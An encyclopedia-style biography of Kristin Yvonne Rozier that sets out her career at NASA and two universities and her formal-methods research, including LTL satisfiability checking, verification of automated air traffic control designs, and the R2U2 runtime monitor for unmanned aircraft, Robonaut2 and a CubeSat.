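# Kristin Yvonne Rozier: career and work in formal methods for aerospace

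## Education, NASA Langley and the doctorate with Moshe Vardi

Kristin Yvonne Rozier is an American computer scientist and aerospace engineer who uses mathematical logic to check that aircraft, spacecraft and air traffic systems behave safely. According to Iowa State University's *Kristin Yvonne Rozier*, she is an associate professor there, with appointments in aerospace engineering, computer science, mathematics, and electrical and computer engineering, and heads the Laboratory for Temporal Logic. Before that she spent about 14 years at two NASA centers, Langley in Virginia and Ames in California. The job dates below come from her biography on the university's aerospace department site, *Kristin Yvonne Rozier, Ph.D*.

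| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | BS in computer science, College of William and Mary, Virginia |
| 2001 | MS in computer science, College of William and Mary |
| 2001–2008 | NASA Langley Research Center |
| 2008–2014 | NASA Ames Research Center |
| 2012 | PhD in computer science, Rice University, Houston |
| 2015–2016 | Assistant professor, University of Cincinnati |
| 2016 to present | Iowa State University; associate professor since 2021 |

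### Formal methods and a small contradiction

Formal methods are mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, designing and verifying hardware and software. Engineers use them when testing is not enough. A test can show that a plane turns right when an obstacle appears on its left. In Futurum Careers' *In conversation with a (highly passionate) temporal logician* (2022), Rozier described a harder case, an automated air traffic control system that must be incapable of telling two planes to get dangerously close under any circumstances. A proof can establish this, at least for a mathematical model of the system, but no number of successful tests can, because the next one might fail.

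The proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Rozier's doctoral work concerned specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes an endless sequence of time steps, and at each step every basic statement is either true or false. LTL adds operators over time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" holds if p is true at every step from now on, and "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step. "Next p" holds if p is true at the next step. "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before then.

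Let p stand for "the cabin door is closed". The requirement "always p" is met if the door stays shut forever, and "eventually not p" is met if the door opens at least once. Logicians call a formula satisfiable if at least one behavior makes it true, so each requirement is satisfiable on its own, but the two together are not. This conflict is easy to see in two lines of text, but nobody can reliably spot one among a few hundred requirements from different teams, so engineers want a program to do this check, which is called satisfiability checking.

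Such a program can work on automata, which are labeled graphs of states and transitions. The automaton for "always p" has one state, with a loop that it can take only at steps where p is true. The automaton for "eventually not p" has two states. It stays in the first while p is true, moves to the second when p is false, and remains there whatever follows. Both are Büchi automata, which accept an endless sequence if the path through the graph visits a final state infinitely often. The final states are the only state of the first automaton and the second state of the other. When the two run side by side, the second automaton can leave its first state only at a step where p is false, but the first automaton has no transition for that step. The pair therefore accepts no sequence, which proves that the two formulas contradict each other.

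Model checking applies the same technique to a system. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, and the tool translates the negation of the specification into an automaton. It then searches for a path that both the model and the automaton allow. Such a path is a counterexample, a step-by-step behavior that violates the specification. If no such path exists, the model meets the specification.

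### The job offer from Langley

Rozier's first two degrees were in computer science, according to Iowa State University's *Kristin-Yvonne Rozier*. Paul K. Stockmeyer supervised her master's. Logic and proofs had interested her most. At Langley she seems to have started in aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air. Her biography lists the Aeroacoustics group among her Langley affiliations, and in a Rice University profile reposted by Iowa State University, she recalls working in "another division" when she came across the Formal Methods Research Group. The group had an opening that required a PhD. She applied without one, and Langley offered her the job on condition that she start a full-time doctorate at once.

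This sequence probably explains a discrepancy in accounts of her career. Iowa State dates her civil service position at Langley from 2001, while other short biographies give 2003 as the year she joined as a research scientist. The Rice profile places the formal methods offer after two years at Langley, which fits 2003, so the later date most likely marks her change of group. It could also mark a change of employer. Her honors include an award from Lockheed Martin Space Operations, a NASA contractor, and she could have started on a contractor's payroll. No account of her career confirms that, and Iowa State's civil service dates count against it.

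She wanted to work on automata, ideally with Moshe Vardi at Rice, who had set out the automata-based approach to model checking with Pierre Wolper in 1986. Vardi became her adviser, with Stockmeyer as co-adviser. NASA gave her two years away for coursework. She spent three semesters in Houston and then followed Vardi to Cambridge, where he had a seven-month sabbatical. After that she did both jobs at once, "working 9-5 for NASA and then 5–3 for Rice", and slept from three to eight in the morning. The work sometimes overlapped, because NASA needed what she was learning at Rice, and most of her publications served both. She moved from Langley to Ames in 2008, where she worked on air traffic control and unmanned aircraft, and finished the doctorate in 2012.

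### Checking the specification first

The published work behind the dissertation, *Explicit or Symbolic Translation of Linear Temporal Logic to Automata* (2013), began with a concern about faulty specifications. A model checker can confirm that a model satisfies a formula, but the formula may not express what its writer meant, and few people look for a mistake after a positive result. *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) gives the example "always, if b1 then eventually b2", where b1 and b2 turn out to be logically equivalent. Every system satisfies that formula, including a broken one. Existing tools could detect a specification that held for an uninteresting reason, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant" in a model where nobody makes requests, but they missed formulas that are true of every system.

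The opposite mistake is writing a formula that no system can satisfy. The checker then always produces a counterexample, and an engineer may look for a fault in a sound design.

Rozier and Vardi proposed testing both the specification and its negation for satisfiability. If either is unsatisfiable, the specification contains an error. This is a minimum standard, because requirements can be consistent and still not describe the intended aircraft. Passing also does not show that a system could meet the requirements however its environment behaves. That stronger property, called realizability, takes much more computation to check.

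The satisfiability test needs hardly any new software. The user gives an ordinary model checker a universal model, which allows every possible sequence of truth values, and checks whether the model satisfies "not φ", where φ is the specification. Any counterexample is a behavior that makes φ true, so φ is satisfiable exactly when the check fails. For the cabin door, the checker would search every possible history of the door and find none that meets both requirements.

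The difficulty is the automaton's size. An explicit tool writes out the automaton state by state, and building this graph is hard, while searching it is comparatively easy. A symbolic tool describes states by the values of Boolean variables and transitions by constraints between the present values and the next ones. It produces this description quickly and does most of the computation in the search, usually on compressed structures called binary decision diagrams (BDDs). If the requirement is that n different events all eventually happen, the automaton has to keep track of which have happened so far, so even the smallest one has 2<sup>n</sup> states, which is 1,024 for ten events and over a million for twenty. The number of variables in a symbolic description grows only in proportion to n.

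### The 2006 experiments

Many researchers had published explicit translation methods by then, and they had mostly judged them by how small an automaton they produced. Rozier and Vardi tested whether the tools could finish checking a formula. In the fall of 2006, they used a Rice computing cluster to compare essentially every publicly available explicit translator, using the model checker Spin for the search, with the symbolic tools CadenceSMV, NuSMV and SAL-SMC. They set a limit of four hours per formula.

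They used three kinds of formula. The random formulas came in sets of 250, with one to three variables. Pattern formulas repeated a fixed structure at growing sizes, like the n events above. Counter formulas described an n-bit binary counter that starts at zero and goes up by one forever, so exactly one sequence satisfies each formula. The counter formulas are a more convincing test of correctness. Most of the random formulas were satisfiable, so a program that always answered "satisfiable" would have done well on them.

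The explicit tools' performance fell sharply once automata passed about 1,000 states, and most timed out or crashed before reaching a 10-bit counter. On random formulas, most failed before length 60. The two best, Spot and LTL2BA, handled lengths up to about 150, while the symbolic tools CadenceSMV and NuSMV handled lengths over 200 in a few seconds. Worse, every explicit tool gave at least one wrong answer, often without warning. Rozier and Vardi found no wrong answers from the symbolic tools over many thousands of formulas.

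The evidence for that last result is not fully independent, because for random formulas "correct" meant agreeing with CadenceSMV and NuSMV, which descend from the same program and use the same basic translation. An error common to both would not have shown up. The counter formulas give better support because their correct answers were known. The symbolic tools also had weaknesses. SAL-SMC could not handle counters larger than 8 bits, and Spot beat all the symbolic tools on one family of three-variable counters.

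The experiments also gave evidence against the practice of judging translators by automaton size. LTL2Buchi built notably compact automata, which Spin searched quickly, but it took so long to build them that Spot and LTL2BA scaled much further.

Spot's performance in the 2006 tests was at least partly due to its programming rather than the explicit method. Its developer, Duret-Lutz, reported in *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot* that the wrong automaton for the 10-bit counter came from a digit 1 typed in place of a lowercase L. He also found that Spot spent 27% of its time on the 8-bit formula tracking which parts of formulas were in use. The next version ran about five times faster with the same translation algorithm. The 2006 results therefore rank particular programs, and are weaker evidence about the limits of explicit translation. Duret-Lutz's account also supports Rozier and Vardi's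 other main finding, that most of the translators were research prototypes well short of industrial quality.

### PANDA

Rozier and Vardi pointed out in *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking* that symbolic translation had done better despite much less research. That made it the obvious place to look for improvement. CadenceSMV and NuSMV both used an encoding that Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and Kiyoharu Hamaguchi had published in 1997. In *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* (2011), Rozier and Vardi broke this encoding into four choices and tried the alternatives.

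One choice is whether to reduce the formula to a few basic operators or push every "not" inward until it stands directly before a basic statement. Another is whether the automaton's acceptance condition attaches to states or to transitions. The third is how to constrain the variables that stand for parts of the formula. In what they call a "fussy" encoding, such a variable is true exactly when its condition holds. In a "sloppy" one, the condition must hold when the variable is true but may or may not hold when it is false, which often leads to smaller BDDs. The last choice is the order of the variables in the BDD, which can make an enormous difference and is very hard to optimize. They tried six orders. The basic-operator form works only with fussy constraints and acceptance on states, giving six encodings. The other form works with every combination, giving 24 more.

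They ran all 30 encodings on 60,000 random formulas and 13 families of counter and pattern formulas, using CadenceSMV as the search engine. No encoding was best for every formula, and seven were never the best for any. Pushing negations inward usually helped, but for one random formula the best encoding that didn't do this was more than four times faster. They could not predict the best encoding from simple features of a formula, such as how many of each operator it contained.

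Rozier and Vardi's tool PANDA, short for "Portfolio Approach to Navigate the Design of Automata", avoids having to predict the fastest encoding by running several in parallel and stopping as soon as one finishes. On some pattern families, CadenceSMV's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables, but PANDA's did not. On three-variable counters, CadenceSMV ran out of memory after 10,240 states, while PANDA's best encoding reached 491,520. These sizes work out to 10-bit and 15-bit counters. All 30 encodings and CadenceSMV gave the same result for every formula.

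The comparison favors PANDA in one respect, because it counts only the winning encoding's time against CadenceSMV's and ignores the processors used to run the other encodings. This hardly matters for a design team with spare machines and a deadline. On a single processor, PANDA's advantage would shrink, and it could disappear for formulas where the gain was modest.

### Explicit translation again

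In the year of her PhD, Rozier returned to explicit translation for a narrower task. *Deterministic Compilation of Temporal Safety Properties in Explicit State Model Checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2012) deals with safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Because the bad thing only has to happen once, a finite stretch of behavior is enough to expose a violation. A safety property can therefore be represented by a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible path for any given behavior, so the model checker does not also have to search for a path through the specification. Researchers had mostly avoided this approach because the size of such an automaton is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula, compared with singly exponential for the usual kind.

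In practice the worst case hardly mattered. Rozier and Vardi devised 26 ways of writing these automata for Spin, and one consistently outperformed the rest. On 14 safety formulas from the literature, checked against a universal model with 34 variables, it cut total checking time from about 62.5 hours with Spot's automata to about 34 hours. Preparing the automata took 6 seconds instead of 4.5. The extra preparation time is worthwhile for engineers, who write a property once and recheck it each time the design changes. The gains varied a good deal, though, and for one formula on a slightly larger model, the time fell only from 77 minutes to 71. Universal models are also artificial, so results on a real design might differ.

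All these figures are for tools from 2006 to 2012. Satisfiability checking has since moved toward programs that use SAT solvers, which are fast general-purpose engines for logical formulas without time operators. *SAT-based explicit LTL reasoning and its application to satisfiability checking*, by Li, Zhu, Vardi and colleagues, describes a checker that uses a SAT solver to construct states explicitly. The checker significantly outperformed every existing LTL satisfiability checker, including symbolic ones. Rozier later joined Li and Vardi in extending satisfiability checking to mission-time LTL, a variant with finite time bounds.

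## Research at NASA Ames on air traffic control and unmanned aircraft

Rozier worked in the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames from 2008 until the end of 2014. She had ties to its Robust Software Engineering group and its Discovery and Systems Health group. In her research there, she checked designs for automated air traffic control before anyone built them, and she helped create a monitor that lets an unmanned aircraft detect its own faults in flight.

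In 2008 she also helped found the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, an annual conference first held in 2009. According to Iowa State University, she has served on its steering committee since then. She and Julia Badger edited its proceedings in 2014 and 2019.

### A protocol for automated air traffic control

Human controllers keep aircraft apart in the United States, and each can follow only a limited number of planes at once. "Under the current design, the air space is actually full," Rozier said in the University of Cincinnati's *CEAS Professor Works With NASA to Solve Complex Issues*. NASA was working on a more automated system as part of NextGen, the US program to modernize air traffic control. One candidate, the Automated Airspace Concept, divided the job among three programs because a single program handling every kind of conflict would have been too slow on existing hardware.

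| Program | Time before the predicted conflict | Where it runs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResolver | 3 to 20 minutes | Ground | The controller approves each new route and sends it |
| TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment) | Under 3 minutes | Ground | The controller, until 1 minute remains; then TSAFE takes over |
| TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) | Under 30 seconds | Each aircraft | TCAS advises the pilot directly |

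A pilot with several instructions follows TCAS first, then TSAFE, then the controller.

NASA had studied the three programs one at a time, assuming that if each worked well alone, they would work well together. Yang Zhao, of the University of California, Riverside, and Rozier tested that assumption in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* (2012; journal version 2014). The concept existed only in ordinary English, so Zhao and Rozier spent about 100 person-hours interviewing its designers and then wrote a model for the NuSMV model checker.

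For each pair of aircraft, the model has one variable that records whether TSAFE detects no conflict, a conflict more than a minute away, or a closer one. Other variables record which commands the programs and the controller have sent and which the pilots have carried out. The model leaves out routes and positions. The full version has 97 true-or-false variables and three aircraft, which the designers agreed was enough to produce every important case.

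Zhao and Rozier wrote two sets of formulas. They based the first on the designers' description and used it to check that the model matched that description. For example, if the controller hands a conflict to TSAFE, TSAFE must send a command at the next step. The second set described safe operation and included the requirement that "every TSAFE alert is eventually resolved".

They then ran satisfiability checks with PANDA, the tool from Rozier's doctorate, and found a mistake of their own. Engineers often add "fairness" conditions to a model to make the checker ignore behaviors where the system is stuck forever. Zhao and Rozier had required the state "no TSAFE alert" to keep recurring. But if that state always comes back, every alert must end, so the formula about resolving alerts would have been true even if TSAFE did nothing. They switched to a weaker condition that allowed an alert to stay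 unresolved, but not to stay more than a minute away forever. Each satisfiability check took less than a minute.

Checking all the properties took more than nine hours, which is too slow for designers who make frequent changes. Zhao and Rozier therefore made a second version of the model in which the aircraft variables could take any value at each step. It allows every behavior of the full model plus many impossible ones, so an LTL property that holds for it also holds for the full model. This version took half an hour to check, and only the properties that failed on it had to be checked on the full model.

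Two safety requirements also failed on the full model. In the first counterexample, TSAFE detects a conflict less than a minute away between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3. It takes control of both but sends a new route only to Aircraft 3, since Aircraft 1 doesn't need to change course. Just before the handover, the controller sends Aircraft 1 a command. The pilot, who has not heard about the handover and has no higher-priority instruction, obeys and may fly into the path of Aircraft 3. The designers responded by requiring TSAFE to send a "hold current route" command in such cases.

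The second counterexample starts with a TSAFE command to Aircraft 1. Before the pilot can act on it, TCAS raises an alert, which takes priority. Meanwhile, TSAFE detects another conflict and makes a new plan that moves only Aircraft 2 and 3. Nobody cancels the old command, so the pilot of Aircraft 1 finishes the TCAS maneuver and then carries out an instruction that no longer fits the situation. The designers added a cancellation notice.

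These flaws are convincing because they arise even though the model assumes that all three programs give correct solutions, no message is lost, no hardware fails, and pilots and controllers do their jobs perfectly. The same assumptions weaken the positive results, because a property that passed would hold in an airspace without breakdowns or human error, and real airspace has both.

Pass-or-fail answers are also of limited use for choosing between two designs that both pass. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Comparative Analysis of Automated Air Traffic Control Systems*, Zhao and Rozier (2014) calculated the probability that a conflict would go unresolved. They modeled the separation programs as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the system changes state with fixed probabilities at each time step. They used a continuous-time chain for new conflicts and pilots' reactions, which can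 come at any moment. Designers could then change a parameter and see how much the risk changed.

### Dividing the work between ground and aircraft

NASA had not settled which tasks belonged on the ground and which on the aircraft, a problem it called the functional allocation question. Two kinds of aircraft might have to share the same airspace. Ground-separated aircraft rely on air traffic control to keep them away from others, while self-separating aircraft carry software that finds conflicts and changes course without first getting permission.

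Rozier worked on this with Cristian Mattarei, Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Gario and Stefano Tonetta of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. The papers came out after she had left Ames, but the designs and questions came from NASA. The first comparison appeared in *Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design*.

Their model replaces geometry with "conflict areas". Two aircraft are in the same area if their intended routes would bring them too close together in a given period. NASA's safe distance was 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally. Each aircraft has an intended area for each of four periods, called current, near, mid and far. The model alternates between two phases. In the first, the aircraft and the ground exchange plans and may change them. In the second, time moves forward and the near plan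 becomes the current one. Two aircraft that share an area in the current period have lost separation, but if they share one in a later period, there is still time to resolve the conflict.

The central property is that no two aircraft ever lose separation. Stronger versions require that no conflict appears in the near, mid or far plans. With two aircraft of each kind, the design met all of these when aircraft shared their far plans, but failed the far version when they did not. The self-separating aircraft were responsible for their own long-range conflicts, but could not detect those with ground-separated aircraft whose far plans they did not have. Ground control could have helped, but it intervenes only when an aircraft requests it, and no aircraft had the information to recognize that a request was needed.

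Mattarei and colleagues then modeled component failures, using a program to compute each design's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that can cause a loss of separation. In the same two-and-two case, sharing the ground-separated aircraft's far plans reduced the dangerous pairs of faults from 16 to 12. Dangerous triples rose from 23 to 35, mostly because some losses of separation that had required two faults now required at least three. For example, two aircraft could lose separation if both lost contact with the ground. Once they shared plans, the self-separating one could still get out of the way unless there was at least one more fault. Five single faults could cause a loss of separation with or without sharing.

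In *Model Checking at Scale* (2016), Gario, Cimatti and colleagues extended the comparison to a much larger set of designs. They varied the mix of aircraft, who was responsible for separating the self-separating ones, which kind of aircraft had to give way, how much of their plans aircraft shared, how many rounds of messages they exchanged, and which conflict-resolution software they carried. These variations gave 20,250 possible designs. NASA's experts picked the 1,620 they considered most useful, and the team checked all of them.

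There were too many models to write by hand, so the team modeled each component once, with settings for its variants, and gave it a "contract", an LTL formula specifying what the component guarantees. If all the parts of an aircraft meet their contracts, the aircraft meets its own, so a change to one part requires rechecking only that part. The team used more than 130 contracts. A program then assembled the designs. Their models averaged 10<sup>107</sup> states, and the team checked each against 346 properties on a cluster with 72 processor cores. The slowest steps took under an hour for most designs and several hours for about a tenth of them.

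Most designs prevented loss of separation as long as nothing broke. Any one of three conditions was enough to guarantee it: every aircraft is ground-separated, the ground handles the self-separating aircraft's long-range conflicts, or the ground handles their shorter-range ones. The counterexamples for other designs included two problems that researchers already knew about:

- In a "side-walk" conflict, two aircraft avoid each other by moving into the same free area, like pedestrians who both step to the same side. Software that takes the other aircraft's likely move into account prevents this.
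- In a "coincidental" conflict, two separate pairs of aircraft each solve their own problem, but one aircraft from each pair moves into the same place. A second round of messages fixes it for four aircraft. For n aircraft, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the logarithm of n.

The third problem, which was new, arose in designs that let a self-separating aircraft ask the ground to take over, for example after a fault. The other aircraft did not know about the request and expected it to behave as before, while the ground gave it a route without considering what they expected. Every design with this backup failed the separation requirement unless the model assumed that self-separating aircraft would resolve conflicts among themselves. The backup was meant to make the system safer, but nobody had specified what the other aircraft needed to know. Gario and colleagues proposed either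 telling the other aircraft about the request or changing the ground's algorithm, but did not test these fixes.

They also compared how the designs performed when communications failed. The aircraft-to-aircraft broadcast system, ADS-B, mattered less than the link to the ground. More than 800 designs kept the probability of losing separation below 1 in 10,000 when the broadcast was unreliable and the ground link was very reliable, but fewer than 100 did when the reliabilities were reversed. The team had to assume the failure rates because the components did not yet exist, so the comparison is more informative than the probabilities.

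According to FBK's *Formal Comparative Analysis for the Automated Air Traffic Control Design*, NASA discussed and validated the results. This supports the model as a fair account of what the designers intended, but it cannot show that a finished system would behave the same way. The model has one ground control, at most four aircraft, and no flight paths. Four aircraft are probably enough to model a single conflict, since even three-way conflicts are very rare. A larger limitation is that the only designs free of far-range conflicts among self-separating aircraft used the idealized software, which the team had defined as resolving those conflicts.

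### R2U2 and the Swift UAS

Checking a design cannot prevent an altimeter from breaking during a flight, and Rozier and Schumann (2017) pointed out in *R2U2* that engineers cannot exhaustively verify every subsystem of a modern aircraft. Some checks therefore have to continue while the aircraft is flying, which is called runtime verification. It covers only the flight in progress, but it uses what the real hardware is doing instead of a model of it.

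Rozier led a NASA project on health management for unmanned aerial systems (UAS), which are aircraft without a pilot on board and their control equipment. According to Futurum Careers, planned missions to watch wildfires with the Swift, a UAS at Ames, inspired R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit). Rozier developed R2U2 with Johann Schumann at Ames and Thomas Reinbacher of the Vienna University of Technology, and the three presented it in 2014 at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analyzing systems.

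R2U2 was strictly required to be unobtrusive. Flight software is certified in a fixed form, and extra monitoring code could change its timing or take memory it needs, so the certified behavior would no longer be guaranteed. R2U2 therefore only reads sensor values and commands as they travel along the aircraft's data bus. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure. The Swift's standard design already included one, so R2U2 needed no additional board.

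The first step turns signals into true-or-false statements. For example, R2U2 can smooth an altimeter's slightly noisy readings and compare the result with a threshold to produce a statement such as "the aircraft is climbing".

Temporal observers then check how these statements change over time. Ordinary LTL is awkward here. The formula "always, if there is a climb command, the aircraft eventually climbs" can never fail during a flight, because the aircraft might still climb later. R2U2's formulas put time limits on the operators, an approach that became mission-time LTL (MLTL). With a limit of three seconds, the requirement is:

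always (climb command → eventually<sub>[0,3]</sub> climbing)

Suppose a climb command comes at second 10. The aircraft has obeyed if it is climbing at second 10, 11, 12 or 13. If it has not climbed by second 11 or 12, the requirement is neither met nor broken yet. If it still has not climbed by second 13, the monitor reports a violation at that second, and a climb at second 14 would not change that.

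R2U2 runs two observers for each formula. The synchronous observer immediately outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step. The asynchronous observer waits until it can output a definite result, and the maximum wait is known in advance from the formula's time limits. In the example, the result for second 10 is "maybe" until either the aircraft climbs or second 13 arrives. A flight computer may need the early result to react quickly, even when it isn't final.

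Time limits also keep the hardware small. Until the first violation, a monitor for this formula has to store only how long the oldest pending command has been pending, because one climb satisfies every pending command. With one reading per second, a one-hour deadline would need only a 12-bit counter. The observers are also modular, so engineers can load new formulas between flights without redesigning the circuit.

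A violation can have more than one possible cause. If the monitor reports no climb, the engine may be weak, or the aircraft may be climbing with a broken altimeter. R2U2 passes the observers' results to a Bayesian network, a graph of possible causes and their effects with a probability for each connection. The network computes how likely each fault is, given all of those results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it helps to combine checks. Suppose the barometric altimeter is faulty on 1% of flights, and that a faulty one disagrees with the laser altimeter 90% of the time and a healthy one 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 flights, the two would disagree on 90 flights with a faulty barometric altimeter and 99 with a healthy one. A single disagreement therefore raises the probability of a fault from 1% to only about 48%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also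 fails, the probability rises to about 99%.

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann proved that their observers implement the formulas correctly, and they tested R2U2 on real flight data from the Swift. The proof doesn't cover the diagnosis, which depends on the probabilities engineers put into the network. Nor can an observer detect a fault that none of its formulas describes. Recorded data is a good test of whether the method works despite real sensor noise, but it is weaker evidence about how an aircraft should act on the diagnosis, which is a question for later flights.

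### Honors for her NASA work

Rozier's best-known honor from these years is the Initiative-Inspiration-Impact Award from Women in Aerospace, a professional association. She was the award's first recipient. The citation in SpaceNews credits her with the specification, verification and validation of a NextGen air traffic control candidate, and the association also recognized her as a mentor and role model. The award dates from 2013. Press coverage that September listed the winners, and Women in Aerospace scheduled the awards dinner for October 29. Some accounts date the award to 2014, probably because an Ames newsletter reported it in April of that year.

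The Intelligent Systems Technical Committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics gave her a Distinguished Service Award the same year.

Rozier shared a 2014 NASA Group Achievement Award with the agency's Prognostics team for work on unmanned aircraft. The University of Cincinnati's *CEAS Welcomes NASA Award Winner, Kristin Yvonne Rozier* (2015) gives the project's name as "Intelligent Hardware-Enabled Sensor and Software Safety and Health Management for Autonomous UAS".

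Two other honors probably date from her time at Langley. The American Helicopter Society gives its Howard Hughes Award for advances in helicopter technology, which fits her early work in aeroacoustics much better than her work in logic. The contractor Lockheed Martin Space Operations gave her the Lightning Award, but it is unclear whether the award was for a particular project.

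## Professorships at Cincinnati and Iowa State

Rozier became an assistant professor of aerospace engineering and computer science at the University of Cincinnati in January 2015. She ran the Laboratory for Temporal Logic there and stayed for three semesters. According to bepress' *About Kristin Yvonne Rozier*, she moved in the summer of 2016 to Iowa State, where she heads a laboratory of the same name.

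Her main post at Iowa State University is in aerospace engineering. The university lists her positions in computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and mathematics as courtesy appointments.

She also holds two endowed posts. In September 2020, while still an assistant professor, she received the Black and Veatch Building a World of Difference fellowship. She was one of two Iowa State researchers chosen, according to Iowa State University's *Aerospace Engineering’s Rozier receives Black and Veatch Building a World of Difference*. She was promoted to associate professor in 2021. The second post is a professorship endowed by Dennis Muilenburg, a former chief executive of Boeing, and Rebecca Muilenburg. Burnett-Larkins announced it in *Kristin-Yvonne Rozier receives Muilenburg professorship in Aerospace Engineering* without giving a date. Burnett-Larkins's 2022 profile of Rozier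 lists only the Black and Veatch title, so she probably received the professorship that year or later.

Rozier is an associate professor at Iowa State University, although the engineering college's title for her, "Dennis and Rebecca Muilenburg Professor", is easy to mistake for a promotion. The university's aerospace site listed her as "Muilenburg Associate Professor" in 2026, and there is no sign of a promotion since.

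### The CAREER award and later grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its CAREER awards to junior faculty for five-year plans of research and teaching. Applicants get at most three attempts. Rozier won on her first, half a year after she became eligible, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Engineering Researchers Receive Prestigious NSF CAREER Awards*. Her project asked how unmanned aircraft could safely enter the national airspace, and it had three lines of research:

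- On the aircraft, she would develop monitors such as R2U2 and reusable patterns for writing their specifications.
- For the airspace, she would continue comparing NASA's air traffic designs and extend the models to unmanned aircraft.
- In theory, she would look for faster ways to check safety properties.

In the third line of work, Rozier and Rohit Dureja developed FuseIC3, an algorithm for checking many similar designs. It extends IC3, a model checking algorithm that builds a series of "frames". Each frame is a set containing every state the system can reach within a certain number of steps, and possibly some it cannot. IC3 normally starts from scratch for each design, but FuseIC3 starts with the frames from the previous design and repairs the parts that don't fit the new one.

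Dureja and Rozier tested FuseIC3 on the 1,620 air traffic designs from the earlier work with FBK, using 34 safety properties. According to the Laboratory for Temporal Logic's *CAREER* poster, FuseIC3 was on average 5.48 times faster than checking each design separately, but the median speedup was only 1.75 times. A few very large gains evidently raised the average, and a typical check should take a little over half as long as it would separately.

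The award also paid for an open-source drone. Small commercial drones overheated, ran out of battery too soon for serious experiments, and had cramped, awkwardly shaped payload bays. Seven undergraduates designed OpenUAS, an inexpensive, hand-launched electric plane built from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts. One of them, Abigail Gries, later became a systems engineer at Collins Aerospace. Christopher Johannsen led the paper on version 1.0 in 2021, and a 16-student team was working on the drone the following year.

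The Cincinnati grant, no. 1552934, ran only from February 15 to November 30, 2016, according to CPS-VO's *CAREER*, a record on a website for NSF-funded research. Rozier later submitted a poster with the same project title, CPS-VO's *CAREER* (2021), which carries the number 1664356. The second number is almost certainly for the continuation of the award at Iowa State, because the titles match and the Cincinnati period ended soon after she moved. Her Iowa State papers still credit the old number as late as 2022.

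In 2016 she also received a NASA Early Career Faculty award to adapt R2U2 for space. In her project summary, *Multi-Platform, Multi-Architecture Runtime Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, she proposed hardware and software versions for rovers, small satellites and unmanned aircraft flying on other planets.

A $1.2 million NSF grant followed for 2021 to 2023. Rozier led it with Phillip Jones, of electrical and computer engineering, and Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, of computer science. They wanted to monitor systems whose parts work on very different timescales. A spacecraft might have to finish a maneuver within an hour and restart a failed motor controller within ten milliseconds. A single formula covering both would have to count the hour in milliseconds, which takes 3.6 million steps. In *CPS*, the three researchers described a new language, MLTLM, in which different parts of a formula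 can use different timescales. They also worked on monitors that predict what a system will do next, because a definite result can come too late to act on.

### Robonaut2's knee

Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station. Its leg joints contain springs, and its controller calculates the force on a joint by using position sensors to measure how far the spring has twisted. Occasionally a sensor's reading is off by about 120 degrees at startup. The controller then calculates a dangerous force and freezes the robot, sometimes in the middle of a task, until ground controllers work out what happened.

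*Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, a 2020 paper by Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, describes using R2U2 to distinguish a faulty sensor from a real force. NASA would not launch new hardware for this, so the monitor had to fit into the unused part of a reconfigurable chip beside the robot's knee without slowing the joint controller. Even the smallest existing version of R2U2 was too big.

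Kempa and colleagues therefore redesigned how R2U2 stores intermediate results. R2U2 evaluates a formula in parts and keeps each part's results in a queue until another part needs them. In the new design, several parts can read the same queue, so R2U2 evaluates a repeated expression only once. On 10,000 random formulas, the redesign cut the number of parts by 27% and the total queue space by 4%.

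They also had to rewrite the specification. The first version used a vote among three sensors. If the two position sensors differed by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), the one that disagreed with the motor's encoder was considered faulty. Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the same problem, and its recordings showed that the encoder, which was supposed to settle the vote, had failed at the same time as the other sensors, jumping to 998 radians (about 159 full turns).

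The second version used that jump to identify the faulty position sensor. It divided the joint's range into six regions of about one radian each. When the encoder reading went out of range, the faulty sensor was the one whose reading had just moved to another region. A working sensor's reading should stay in the same region, because the fault occurs only when a parked joint starts up. This specification needed 154 instructions, but sharing repeated parts reduced the number to 100.

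R2U2 raised the share of the chip's logic in use from 51% to 80% and the number of memory blocks in use from 2 to 27 out of 32. When the team replayed recorded faults through real Robonaut2 hardware, R2U2 detected them and gave no false alarms.

The tests took place on the ground, using hardware NASA had lent, although Burnett-Larkins lists "the humanoid robot on the ISS" among the systems R2U2 has verified. They are good evidence that the monitor fits on the chip and runs fast enough, but weaker evidence of how reliably it would diagnose another knee, because recordings of the same fault had shaped the specification.

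### The CySat-I satellite

CySat-I was a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread that Iowa State students designed and built to measure soil moisture. About 25% of these satellites, called CubeSats, fail, and the power system causes roughly a third of the failures. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I* (2022), Aurandt, Jones and Rozier wrote 22 specifications for CySat-I's power system. They ran R2U2 as software on the satellite's main computer, where it used 0.8% of the memory.

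The space station requires a newly released CubeSat to keep everything but its power system and main computer off for 30 minutes. R2U2 checked CySat-I every five seconds, so 30 minutes was 360 steps:

always<sub>[0,360]</sub> (radio off and payload off and the other listed systems off)

After that, a different kind of rule applied. For example, if the radio was on, its power line had to be on too. Each violation triggered a prepared response, such as resetting the connection between the computer and the power system.

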